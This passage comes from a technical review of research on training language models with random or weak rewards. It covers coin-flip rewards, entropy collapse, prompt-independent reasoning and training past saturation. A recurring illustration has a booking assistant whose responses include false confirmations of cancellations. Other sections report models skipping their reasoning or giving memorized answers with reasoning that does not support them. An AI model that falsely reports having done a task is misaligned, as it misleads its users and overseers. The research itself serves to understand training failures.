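A gain can also be an artifact of measurement. If a model can already solve a problem but the scoring program misreads its answer, training may raise the score only by improving how the answer is presented.

*Heuristics Considered Harmful* (Oertell and colleagues, 2025) makes an objection of this kind. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), it attributes the gains to quirks of the training algorithms and to evaluation artifacts. In Oertell and colleagues' experiments, random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse. But these experiments were not a close replication. Chen and colleagues note that Oertell's team cut responses off at 1,024 tokens, used different training problems, halved the batch size and used a learning rate one-fifth as large. The lower learning rate might have changed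 the model too little for an effect to appear.

Stronger support comes from *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the researchers who reported the original result. It found that a prompt unrelated to mathematics raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 19.4% over the default prompt. This gain required no training and was close to the gain from coin flips, so the original score of 49.4% greatly understated what the model could already do.

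In a critique of several papers on training with weak rewards, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu conclude that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model given a few worked examples in its prompt, since adding those examples requires no training. If the untrained model is tested with an unfavorable prompt instead, training can appear to have added an ability the model already had.

### Stronger models and the misalignment formula

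Chen and colleagues repeated the coin-flip training with nearly the same settings as Shao and colleagues but found a different effect from clipping. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. In their runs, clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens, and they calculated that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

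That ratio alone does not show whether the gain depends on clipping, since the larger part averages to zero while even a small bias can accumulate. The training runs are stronger evidence, because if models can improve without clipping, it is not necessary for the gain. Clipping does affect the variety of the model's responses.

Some models outside the Qwen2.5-Math family also improved. R1-Distill-Llama-8B was trained by its developers on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. Without clipping, coin-flip rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but its gradients exploded around step 150 and its accuracy collapsed. It also improved with clipping. QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, improved when trained on hard AIME problems, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated without clear progress on the same problems. The small Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not achieve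 similar gains on the easier problems.

Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that contamination doesn't explain the gains. But they also report contamination on MATH-500 in both the distilled Llama's base model and its teacher, whereas Yan and colleagues found no memorization in the base Llama. The small Qwen model may be contaminated too, so its failure to improve suggests that contamination is not enough to produce a gain. The distilled Llama's gains could still have come from contamination.

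Their own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to strong models. Suppose 12 of 16 responses are right. A correct checker gives an average reward of 0.75, so each right response is 0.25 above average, and the 12 together are 3 above it. This total measures the push toward right answers, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. With coin flips, every response is on average exactly at the mean, so the average total is zero. Chen and colleagues define the damage as the difference between the two totals, which here is 3. For n_c right responses in a group of G,

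expected damage = n_c × (G − n_c) / G

The variance of the damage is a quarter of this number. For groups of 16, the formula gives:

| Right responses | Push from a correct checker | Average push from coin flips | Expected damage | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 | 0.87 |
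| 14 | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 | 0.66 |

The expected damage always equals the full push that a correct checker would have given. It is small for a model with 14 right responses only because that push would also have been small. The formula is symmetric between right and wrong responses, so the expected damage is the same for a model with 2 right responses as for one with 14.

Chen and colleagues add that the kind of damage depends on the model's strength. With 12 right responses and 4 wrong ones, a coin on average fails to reward six right responses and mistakenly rewards two wrong ones. With 4 right and 12 wrong, it fails to reward two right responses and mistakenly rewards six wrong ones. The difference is real, but in the first case the coin also rewards the other six right responses and rejects the other two wrong ones, so the effects on the average update cancel.

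So the theoretical model can explain why accuracy fluctuates less once the model being trained gets most problems right. It cannot explain why accuracy would rise, because the best outcome it allows is no push in either direction. The last column shows how luck could affect training. With 12 right responses, a typical group pushes the model being trained toward or away from right answers by about 0.87, compared with a steady push of 3 from a checker.

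### The same coin flips for two models

Mao and colleagues designed an experiment that rules out several of these explanations at once. They used two copies of OLMo-2-7B, whose developers have published versions from many points in its training. One copy came from the end of pre-training, which uses mostly web text. The other came from shortly after the start of mid-training, a later stage with more carefully selected data, including mathematics.

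Each copy answered each of 500 generated arithmetic word problems four times. The researchers assigned coin-flip rewards to the answers, then trained both copies on the same answers and rewards. They repeated this 16 times with new answers and coin flips, and tested accuracy on 200 other problems.

| Answers written by | Copy trained | Before | Best of 16 runs | Mean of 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
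| Earlier copy | Earlier | 2.5% | 9.5% | 3.1% |
| Earlier copy | Later | 13.5% | 80.0% | 18.0% |
| Later copy | Earlier | 2.5% | 14.0% | 5.4% |
| Later copy | Later | 13.5% | 57.0% | 27.2% |

The training used no clipping, and exactly the same wrong answers were rewarded by accident for both copies. So neither clipping nor the misalignment formula can explain why the later copy changed so much more. Mao and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on what the model has already learned, including skills it does not yet use reliably.

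The run that went from 13.5% to 80.0% was the best of 16. The mean gain in that row was only 4.5 points, and the median run ended at 11.5%, below where it started. Without the best run, the mean gain would have been 0.4 points. Choosing the best run also requires the answer key, which brings back some of the information that the coin flips removed. Picking one run out of 16 supplies at most four bits of information, but here that choice can mean the difference between a model with 80.0% accuracy and one with 1.5%.

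The evidence that the later copy changes more is stronger than the evidence that it improves more. Only one of the six tests the researchers planned in advance held up after correction for multiple testing. It compared how much each copy changed, in either direction, when both trained on the earlier copy's answers.

The scores also depend on how the scoring program finds the answer. Some copies answered the question, then invented and answered another, and the program could pick up the wrong number. When Mao and colleagues ignored everything after the start of a new question, the earlier copy's initial accuracy was 41.5% instead of 2.5%, and the later copy's was 14.5%. Under this rule, training lowered the earlier copy's mean accuracy to 28.8% or 21.2%, depending on whose answers it used, and raised the later copy's to about 39% in both cases. By this measure, the later copy improved substantially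 on average, but the earlier copy started with more ability than the main scores showed.

### Prompts made of random tokens

Coin-flip training still gives the model one source of information, the prompt. To see how much the prompt matters, Mao and colleagues varied the training prompts for a copy of the model from the end of mid-training, which scored 20.5% before this training. Four kinds of prompt kept an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. The fifth consisted entirely of random tokens. The test problems were always real.

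| Training prompt | Runs | Best | Mean | Gained over 10 points | Ended at 5% or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real arithmetic problems | 32 | 78.0% | 14.0% | 3 | 15 |
| The same problems with shuffled words | 16 | 55.5% | 15.6% | 2 | 6 |
| Unrelated questions with the mathematics instruction | 16 | 86.5% | 23.3% | 2 | 1 |
| Random tokens with the mathematics instruction | 32 | 68.5% | 17.5% | 4 | 8 |
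| Random tokens only | 32 | 23.0% | 20.4% | 0 | 0 |

With the instruction, accuracy changed by more than 10 points in half of the 32 runs on random tokens. Without it, accuracy hardly changed, even though the parameters changed by a similar amount. Apparently, the instruction leads the model to produce something like mathematical reasoning even when there is no problem to solve, and the coin flips then alter that behavior, whereas they alter some other behavior when the prompt is only noise.

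The best runs were again unrepresentative. In three of the four conditions with the instruction, including the one with real problems, mean accuracy ended below where it started. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar spread. With random tokens and the instruction, eight Qwen runs ended with accuracies from 0% to 91.5%. The best Llama run reached 64.0%, while the Llama mean fell from 25.5% to 16.6%.

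### Three stages of response

Mao and colleagues also ran ordinary training on 37 copies of OLMo-2 from different points in its development, with each copy learning from its own responses. They describe three stages: dormant, receptive and autodidactic (self-taught).

Very early in pre-training, neither correct rewards nor coin flips helped, and a typical copy gained only about half a point on average with either. By the end of pre-training, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points and coin flips by 4.3. Shortly after mid-training began, coin flips raised it by an average of 26.8 points, because four of the eight runs ended with accuracy between 59.0% and 77.5%.

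The third stage is less stable than its name suggests. Across the 12 copies from mid-training, the mean change under coin flips ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, with an overall average of about +3.7. Only three copies gained more than 10 points on average. Of the 96 runs, 39 ended above their starting accuracy and 56 below it. Thirty-five runs reached 50% at some point, but only 15 ended at or above that level, so further training on coin flips often undid earlier gains.

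The prompt in those 15 successful runs asked for the final answer on a separate line with a particular marker. When Mao and colleagues counted only answers that followed this instruction, all 15 runs scored below 50%, and 11 scored zero. In one example from a run with a different kind of prompt, the model correctly calculated that a customer should get $60 in change but left out the marker. Arithmetic had improved or survived while formatting had worsened, and the coin-flip rewards didn't depend on either.

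These swings may differ in size in other training setups. Mao and colleagues trained small add-on components instead of the whole model, with groups of only four responses and a learning rate 60 times that of Shao and colleagues. But the pattern helps explain the earlier disagreements. If individual runs can end near 0% or near 90%, comparisons between a few runs with clipping and a few without can easily produce opposite results.

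### What is left to learn

Mao and colleagues prove that a model cannot learn from coin-flip rewards which answers are right. We could run the same training twice with the same random numbers, once with the true answer key and once with a key that lists 7 as the answer to every question. The coin flips don't depend on the key, so both runs would produce the same responses, rewards and final model. Any improvement must come from the starting model, the prompts, the training algorithm or luck.

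Updates that average to zero can still change average behavior, because behavior depends nonlinearly on the parameters. Suppose the single parameter θ from the two-response example controls whether the model answers correctly. A model with 13.5% accuracy has θ ≈ −1.86. If noise moves θ up or down by 2 with equal probability, accuracy becomes about 54% or 2%, with an average of 28%. This resembles what happened to OLMo in mid-training, where a few large gains outweighed many losses.

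By the same arithmetic, a model that starts at 86.5% falls to an average of 72%, so this would not explain the gains Chen and colleagues saw in stronger models. Mao and colleagues point out that the average effect of noise in a real network can be positive or negative.

Gains are most plausible in things a model can already do but does inconsistently. It may start using code more often, recalling answers it has memorized, or stopping after the answer instead of inventing another question. Noise can just as easily strengthen a bad habit, but when it strengthens a useful one, even a small change can affect hundreds of test problems, so accuracy can jump by tens of points without any new mathematical skill.

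The effect of random rewards also depends on what the model is trained on. Mao and colleagues describe an experiment by Clay and colleagues (2026) in which Qwen2.5-Math improved under random rewards when it trained on mathematics problems. When it trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, it improved little on one mathematics test and got worse on another. An assistant that learns from its users would train on data more like WildChat, so the headline result from 2025 is a poor guide to how random approval would affect it.

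To test what happens when accurate feedback turns random, Mao and colleagues trained a mid-training copy of OLMo-2 five times, using correct rewards for 50 steps and coin flips for the next 450. Three runs finished at 54.0%, 62.0% and 90.5%. The other two rose to 78.5% and 90.5%, then fell to 1.0% and 3.0%. Five runs are too few to estimate how often such losses occur. Monitoring the rewards would not reveal them, because a coin flip gives a reward half the time whether the model has kept its skill or lost it.

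## Experiments on weak signals: entropy, drift and reasoning that ignores the question

When a reward hardly distinguishes between responses, the KL penalty, the entropy bonus, clipping, sampling noise and other parts of training determine how the model changes. In experiments, this has led to three main outcomes. A model can return to its reference version or stay there. It can give fewer kinds of response to the same prompt. Or its responses can stay varied but depend less and less on the prompt.

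| Outcome | Measure that reveals it | Where it has appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at the reference model or returns to it | KL divergence | Equal scores with a KL penalty |
| Narrows | Entropy | Accurate scores without a KL penalty, coin flips with clipping, rare accidental rewards |
| Stops depending on the prompt | Mutual information | Agents trained on many prompts whose rollouts score nearly the same |

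### Accurate rewards narrow a model first

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, give a formula for how one training step changes entropy:

change in entropy ≈ −η × Cov(log π(y), A(y))

Here η is the step size, A(y) is the advantage of response y, and the covariance is over responses sampled from the policy. The covariance is positive when likely responses tend to score above average. Training then makes likely responses even more likely, and entropy falls. If rare responses score above average, entropy rises. This version is for the natural policy gradient. For the plain gradient, π(y) × A(y) replaces A(y).

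The booking assistant's responses are 60% real cancellations, 10% honest reports of failure and 30% false confirmations. The database checker gives them advantages of +0.82, −1.22 and −1.22, so the covariance is +0.47. A step of size 0.1 lowers entropy from 0.90 to about 0.85. If the checker instead rewarded only the honest reports, the covariance would be −0.47, and the same step would raise entropy to about 0.95.

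In practice the covariance is usually positive, because models tend to be right more often when they are confident. Cui and colleagues trained 11 models on mathematics and coding problems with program-checked answers and no KL penalty. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. They discarded every group of responses that was all right or all wrong, so the fall in entropy came from groups that contained both. A model whose scores stop varying after such training has therefore already lost much of its variety.

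The formula assumes small steps and a separate adjustable number for each response, but responses in a real network share parameters. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) proves that under some conditions, penalties for bad responses lower the probability of every sampled response, including the good ones. The lost probability must go to responses outside the sample.

Tests of the formula have given mixed results. In Cui and colleagues' test on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the covariance and the fall in entropy followed similar curves. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds only weak correlations between the two, and suggests this is because the experiments used a different optimizer from the one the theory assumes. According to *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), even the numerical precision of the calculations affects entropy.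 The formula is therefore better at explaining why entropy tends to fall than at predicting how it changes at individual steps.

### Coin flips narrow a model with clipping and widen it without

With random feedback, a response's advantage averages zero and is independent of its probability. Their covariance is therefore zero, so the formula predicts no change in entropy.

In their coin-flip experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Chen and colleagues found that entropy fell steadily during training with clipping and rose without it. They had set the KL penalty to zero, so nothing pulled the model back toward its starting point.

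They attribute the discrepancy to clipping and to effects proportional to the square of the step size, both of which the formula leaves out. The latter don't cancel, because an upward step and an equally long downward step need not change entropy by opposite amounts.

The two-response example from the theory section shows why. Its single parameter θ determines the probability p of the friendly confirmation. At a 50–50 split, entropy is at its maximum, and a step of 1 in θ in either direction lowers it from 0.69 to 0.58. At a 95–5 split, entropy is 0.20. A step of 1 toward an even split raises it to 0.38, and a step away lowers it to 0.09. These average 0.24, so random steps from the 95–5 split raise entropy on average.

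For two responses and no clipping, Chen and colleagues proved that the average change in entropy is approximately proportional to

−η² × [1 + (1 − 2p) × ln(p / (1 − p))]

The term in brackets is positive only when p is between 0.176 and 0.824. On average, coin flips narrow the policy within that range and widen it outside. Imitating unfiltered samples reduces variety on average from any starting point.

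To see which case applies to a real model, Chen and colleagues sampled 64 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to each of 500 problems. They estimated that the policy was skewed enough for entropy to rise on 358 of them. The estimate is rough, because 64 samples cover only a tiny part of what a model could write, but it agrees with the rise in entropy they saw without clipping.

Clipping adds a term that lowers entropy. This fits the asymmetry Shao and colleagues described, which favors tokens that are already likely. Clipping also limits how far the model moves in one step, which matters when the steps are noise. If the steps are independent and average zero, the typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of their number, so four times as many steps take the model about twice as far.

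Training can break down without clipping. A distilled Llama model trained on coin-flip rewards without clipping gained 11 points and then collapsed. Its responses ran to as many as 8,192 tokens. Chen and colleagues attribute the collapse to oversized updates that clipping would have prevented. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which writes shorter responses, stayed stable without clipping.

Neither raising nor lowering entropy reliably improves accuracy. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder competition problems, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, as before. Some runs improved and others got worse, with or without clipping. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) found a similar mismatch between entropy and accuracy when rewards were accurate. One method drove entropy close to zero early in training, but its 7-billion-parameter model still scored 71.0% on MATH-500.

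### Equal scores hold the model near its reference

When feedback is constant, only the KL penalty and any entropy bonus still train the model, as the theory section explained. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this on problems where an accurate checker almost always gives every attempt at a problem the same score. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B attempted each problem in the MATH collection 512 times. The researchers kept 190 problems that it had either always solved or always failed, then trained it on them with GRPO and a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001).

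The advantages vanished, the KL term dominated the updates, and the model's accuracy did not improve. This result matches the theory, but it tests whether a model stays near its reference more than whether it returns there. A model that starts training as its own reference has no KL penalty to reduce, so with zero advantages, training doesn't change it. Testing the return would require training a model away from its reference with informative rewards and then making every score equal. The experiment also mixed solved and failed problems, so it can't show whether the two have different effects.

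A rare exception among nearly equal scores can have a much larger effect. In the same study, the researchers trained the model on a single geometry problem that it almost always failed. In some of its rare successes, the model gave the correct answer with no reasoning. A lone success in a group of eight responses gets an advantage of +2.65, so training strongly reinforced answering without reasoning. Over 58 steps, the average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 65.0% to 48.4%. Most of the shortening happened in the first 20 steps, before most of the loss in accuracy.

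The checker correctly marked the answer right, but it scored only the answer, and the one response that scored higher than the rest had skipped the reasoning. Here the feedback was nearly constant because almost every response failed. If seven responses succeeded and one failed, the failure would get −2.65, and training would push just as hard away from whatever that response happened to contain.

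Equal scores can also prevent recovery from damage that had another cause. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* describes a run with Clip-Cov, a method Cui and colleagues designed to preserve entropy by blocking some of the updates that reduce it most. Late in training, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 dropped from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps and never recovered. Its responses ran up to the length limit, and the share with a properly marked final answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. The checker was still accurate, but nearly every response around the collapse failed, so most updates contained no differences in reward and had no better responses to reinforce.

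### Varied reasoning can stop depending on the prompt

Entropy doesn't show whether a model adapts its responses to different prompts. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) studied this adaptation in agents, models that act over several turns and write out their reasoning before each action.

Suppose one customer asks the booking assistant to cancel a flight, another to change a seat, a third to add a bag and a fourth to request a refund. Before acting, the assistant writes a line of reasoning, chosen at random from eight equally likely wordings. If each request has its own eight wordings, all about that request, the reasoning is varied and relevant. If the assistant uses the same eight wordings for every request, all variations on "I should check the details and choose the best option", the reasoning is just as varied for any one customer but has nothing to do with the request. Entropy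 for a given request is 2.08 (the natural logarithm of 8) in both cases.

The difference shows up in the mutual information between the prompt and the reasoning, which measures how much the reasoning reveals about which prompt produced it. The total variety of the reasoning splits into two parts:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

X is the prompt and Z is the reasoning. H(Z) is the entropy of the reasoning across all prompts, H(Z | X) is its average entropy for a given prompt, and I(X; Z) is the mutual information between prompt and reasoning. In the example, the mutual information is 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4) when each request has its own wordings, and zero when all requests share them. Wang and colleagues use the term "template collapse" for the failure in which H(Z | X) stays high while I(X; Z) falls toward zero.

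Computing the mutual information exactly would require adding up over all possible texts, so they estimate it from the rollouts in each training batch. The model calculates how probable it finds each piece of reasoning after the prompt that produced it, and after every other prompt in the batch. The estimate is the average of

log probability per token with the true prompt − log of the average probability over all prompts, per token

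If reasoning is equally probable after every prompt, the difference is zero. A simpler version counts how often the reasoning is most probable after the true prompt. With 64 prompts, guessing would be right 1.56% of the time. Both versions reuse the training rollouts and need no additional model.

In the main experiments, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on four tasks. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets and can get them permanently stuck. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid with holes and sometimes moves in a direction it didn't choose. The other two are MetaMathQA, a set of math problems that allows several attempts, and Countdown, an arithmetic game. In runs with no countermeasure, mutual information fell before success rates did, while entropy stayed high. The reasoning also got shorter in all eight environments where Wang and colleagues tracked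 its length.

They then compared runs with different strengths of KL penalty, entropy bonus and a filter described below, using rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the runs in the same order. The rank correlation with task success was +0.39 for the best version of the mutual-information measure and between −0.11 and −0.14 for entropy. Mutual information therefore predicted task success better than entropy did, but only moderately well. Part of its correlation may come from the filter, which tended to raise both mutual information and success.

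Success and the mutual-information measure can also move in opposite directions. In one Sokoban comparison, training on only the highest- and lowest-scoring rollouts for each prompt raised success from 12.9% to 16.8%, while the mutual-information measure fell from 0.83 to 0.20. An agent can evidently act better while its written reasoning contains less information about the situation.

### Weak gradients and a disputed cause

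To find out why the reasoning loses its connection to the prompt, Wang and colleagues sorted prompts into six equal groups by how much the reward varied between rollouts for the same prompt. They then measured the lengths of two gradients for each group. The task gradient, which comes from the reward, was longer for groups whose rewards varied more. The combined gradient of the KL penalty and the entropy bonus was about the same length in all six.

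A short derivation accounts for the first result. The length of the average task gradient is at most the standard deviation of the reward multiplied by the typical length of ∇ log π. Like the bound from Razin and colleagues, this bound applies when the advantages have not been divided by the reward's standard deviation.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty and the entropy bonus dominate training on low-variance prompts. They say both act the same way whatever the prompt, and argue that they gradually erase the differences between responses to different prompts.

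This explanation is doubtful for the KL penalty. The penalty pulls the model toward the reference model's response to each prompt, and the reference model's reasoning depends on the prompt. *RAGEN-2* proves that a model close enough to its reference must have similar mutual information. In its training curves, mutual information falls sharply in the baseline run but stays stable in runs that used KL or entropy regularization as a countermeasure.

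An entropy bonus is a more plausible cause in principle. If it raises the variety of responses to each prompt more than it raises the variety across all prompts, mutual information must fall by the difference. But the stable run with entropy regularization suggests the bonus isn't the whole explanation either.

Noise in the task gradient may matter more. *RAGEN-2* reports in its text that the task gradient nearly vanishes in the group with the least variance, but reports in a figure caption that a substantial gradient remains there and carries almost no useful signal. The caption is plausible for PPO, the method used in the main experiments, because errors in PPO's predicted baseline can produce an update even when all the scores are equal.

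The small differences in reward that remain may also favor the wrong behavior. In Sokoban, each move subtracts 0.1 points, and badly formatted output subtracts another 0.1. Among rollouts that all fail, the one with the fewest moves may score highest.

A more direct experiment supports the link between low reward variance and poor learning, whatever the mechanism. Wang and colleagues ranked the Sokoban prompts by reward variance at each step and did four separate training runs, each using one quarter of the prompts.

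| Prompts used | Range of reward variance | Success | Mutual-information measure | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 4.4–5.6 | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 1.5–4.2 | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 0.0–0.2 | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest variance | 0.0–0.1 | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

Success was about half as high with the low-variance prompts, and mutual information fell from each quarter to the next. Entropy was almost as high in the bottom quarter as in the top one, so a developer who monitored only entropy would have missed the difference.

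These agents lost their connection to the prompt while at least some of their rewards still varied. Wang and colleagues stopped a run if reward variance stayed below 10% of its initial level for five consecutive iterations, so their results do not cover long training on nearly constant scores. In Sokoban, where the baseline agents solved at most 12.9% of puzzles, many low-variance groups were probably shared failures. Approving every response would produce equally weak gradients, but the behavior that drifted would be different.

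### Filtering prompts by reward variance

*RAGEN-2* addresses this by skipping prompts whose rollouts all score about the same. At each step, the software ranks prompts by reward variance and keeps the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total. In one Sokoban experiment, this kept an average of 3.2 prompts out of 8. Because the discarded prompts need no gradient computation, each step also took 26–41% less time.

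The table gives the highest success rate during training for Qwen2.5-3B, without and with the filter. Dr. GRPO is the variant that does not divide by the standard deviation.

| Training method | Sokoban | FrozenLake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.9% → 28.9% | 67.0% → 77.9% | 92.6% → 93.2% | 97.9% → 97.9% |
| DAPO | 16.2% → 21.3% | 66.8% → 68.9% | 90.8% → 93.6% | 95.7% → 97.3% |
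| GRPO | 12.1% → 21.1% | 70.9% → 67.9% | 91.2% → 92.4% | 95.7% → 97.9% |
| Dr. GRPO | 12.1% → 11.7% | 23.2% → 23.8% | 91.2% → 92.6% | 96.5% → 97.9% |

The filter helped most in Sokoban, but it hardly helped there when used with Dr. GRPO. This would make sense if much of the harm comes from dividing by a small standard deviation, since Dr. GRPO already gives low-variance groups little weight. But one comparison on one task is weak evidence for this explanation.

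With GRPO on FrozenLake, the filter made results worse by 3 points here and 5 in a run with larger batches. In the larger run, most prompts had similar reward variance, so the filter discarded useful data more or less at random. Wang and colleagues suggest checking in advance how much the variance differs between prompts. The ratio of the variance's standard deviation to its mean was 0.33 in that run, compared with 1.16 and 1.29 in two Sokoban runs where the filter helped.

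Wang and colleagues also reversed the filter, keeping the Sokoban prompts with the least variance instead of the most. Peak success fell from 44% to 29%, the mutual-information measure fell from 0.89 to 0.47, and entropy rose from 1.47 to 5.31. The weak signals came with much more varied reasoning that had less to do with the puzzle, so weak signals don't always make a model's reasoning less varied.

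High variance need not mean useful information, a weakness of the filter that matters for feedback from people. When Wang and colleagues made the moves in FrozenLake more random, the filter's advantage held up to 50% randomness and disappeared at 80–100%, where luck largely determined the rewards. If customers of the booking assistant approve of everything, the filter can detect that their scores carry no information. But if they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down at random, their scores have the highest variance possible for two-valued feedback, and the filter would select those prompts over ones with accurate but nearly unanimous ratings.

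## Experiments past the ceiling: training on tasks the model already solves

Dropping prompts whose answers all receive the same score rests on the assumption that the model has nothing left to learn from them. This assumption seems safest when the model solves a problem every time and an accurate checker approves every answer. The feedback is then constant because the answers are correct, and a later failure would still lower the score, whereas a customer who approves of everything would approve of the failure too. This difference matters because models in several experiments kept changing, and sometimes improving, long after their training scores had leveled off.

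### Two thousand steps on one problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single algebra problem about the pressure of wind on a sail. Each training step used 128 copies of the problem and eight responses per copy. The model could almost solve the problem before training. Only 6.3% of its responses matched the answer key's 12.8, but another 57.8% gave 12.7, which is more accurate.

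Training accuracy leveled off before step 100, but average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose by 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. In a second run, trained on a single geometry problem, the benchmark average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Wang and colleagues call this post-saturation generalization. Both end points are the steps with the highest benchmark average, which somewhat inflates the gains. The second comparison also starts long after training accuracy had leveled off, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

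Most of the total improvement came early, and much of it came from learning the format. The untrained model scored 36.0% on MATH-500 and put its final answer in the required box in only 60% of responses. Training on the sail problem raised the score to 65.4% with a reward for format alone and to 72.8% with a reward for the right answer. Format doesn't explain the later gains. Accuracy rose from 69.8% at step 60 to 74.0% at step 1,860, while the share of responses with a boxed answer fell slightly from 97%.

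After about 1,400 steps, responses to the training problem mixed the correct calculation with unintelligible text in several languages, while responses to test problems stayed readable. The checker scored only the final answer, so the reward did not penalize the gibberish.

### The few failures that remained

GRPO makes no reward-driven update when every response in a group is right. Wang and colleagues attribute the late gains to the entropy bonus in their recipe, which kept responses varied enough that a few still failed and training accuracy stayed slightly below 100%. At 99.9%, for example, about one of the 128 groups in each step would contain a failure, and the update would push the model sharply away from that response.

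Parts of the objective were removed one at a time to see which ones mattered. The table gives each run's best score on two benchmarks. Weight decay, a common term in training objectives, shrinks the model's parameters slightly at every step.

| Terms in the objective | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 71.8% | 15.4% |
| Reward, weight decay and KL penalty | 70.8% | 15.0% |
| Reward and entropy bonus | 75.6% | 17.1% |
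| Weight decay and KL penalty only | 39.0% | 10.0% |
| Entropy bonus only | 63.4% | 8.8% |

The reward accounts for most of the gain, and the entropy bonus adds a few points. Without the bonus, the model improved little after step 150, soon after its training accuracy leveled off. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the bonus leads the model to try new approaches, while the occasional penalty weeds out those that fail on the training problem. The results are consistent with this hypothesis.

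The last row is close to unconditional approval, which also leaves only the other terms in the objective to train the model. With the entropy bonus alone, accuracy on MATH-500 rose to 63.4% within 20 steps, perhaps through better formatting, then quickly fell to zero as the responses became random. A KL penalty might have slowed this collapse. But the same kind of bonus did no such damage over 2,000 steps when an accurate checker penalized the rare failure. An accurate checker can therefore keep a model's behavior stable even when it almost never finds a failure, whereas a rater that would approve any response cannot.

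Late gains did not appear in every experiment. The MATH-500 score peaked at step 20 with one of the other training problems and at step 80 with another. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct began to get worse before step 200 in almost every setup.

### Models that reach the ceiling quickly learn less

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that little improvement was left after saturation. They trained on eight problems, chosen at random from each level of difficulty, after discarding any that the model had solved in all or none of 16 attempts. They define the saturation step as the first step t at which

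average training reward at t ≥ 0.99 × highest average training reward in the run

The table shows how many points each model gained on a test before that step and the most it gained afterwards. The first three models were trained on mathematics and tested on MATH-500. The last two were trained on graph puzzles and tested on Quantum Lock, a test of similar puzzles.

| Model | Saturation step | Gain before | Further gain after |
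|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | −1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 150 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 29 | 10.1 | 7.1 |

In mathematics, Llama reached its ceiling more than five times as fast as Qwen-Math and gained about a third as much on the test. Part of that gap may come from format, since Qwen-Math models can gain a lot by putting their answers in the right place. On Quantum Lock, a larger share of the gain came after saturation, more than a third for both models. Llama's further gain of −1.9 is puzzling, because Rahman and colleagues define further gain as the best score from the saturation step onward minus the score at that step, which can't be negative. It presumably means accuracy fell.

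The two studies' results differ less than they seem to, because most of the improvement in mathematics came early in both. In the sail run, MATH-500 accuracy rose by 34 points in the first 60 steps and by 4 in the next 1,800.

Several differences could explain the rest. Wang and colleagues ranked 1,209 problems by how much the model's accuracy on each had varied during an earlier training run, chose from that ranking, and followed the most successful ones for longest. Rahman and colleagues chose theirs at random. Their stated objective also has no entropy bonus, the term that seems to have kept failures occurring in the sail run.

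The studies also define saturation differently. Suppose training accuracy jumps to 97% by step 90, then climbs slowly to 99.9%, first passing 98.9% at step 300. The curve looks flat on a chart from step 90, but under the 99% rule it saturates at step 300. Any test gains between those steps would come after saturation in one study and before it in the other. Neither study varied these factors separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

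To find out why some models saturate early, Rahman and colleagues asked a judge model whether the reasoning in each response supported its final answer, a property they call faithfulness. In mathematics, Llama's correct answers came with unsupportive reasoning much more often than Qwen's, even though Llama's responses were more varied. They conclude that Llama had memorized answers to the eight problems. Faithfulness alone did not separate the models on science problems, where all of them scored high, or on graph puzzles, where two models had similar rates. The variety of the faithful responses was the better measure in those areas.

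An intervention gives stronger evidence. Before reinforcement learning, Llama-3.2-3B was trained on 43,500 mathematics problems with either full reasoning or only the final solutions. Full reasoning made the model's responses more faithful, delayed saturation and improved its test results after reinforcement learning on eight problems. Further pre-training on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text strengthened the effect but did not substitute for training on full reasoning. The same preparation also helped when labels were noisy or the model scored itself. But training on full reasoning also changes other things, such as how long the model reasons, so faithfulness could be a sign of good preparation rather than the cause of the improvement.

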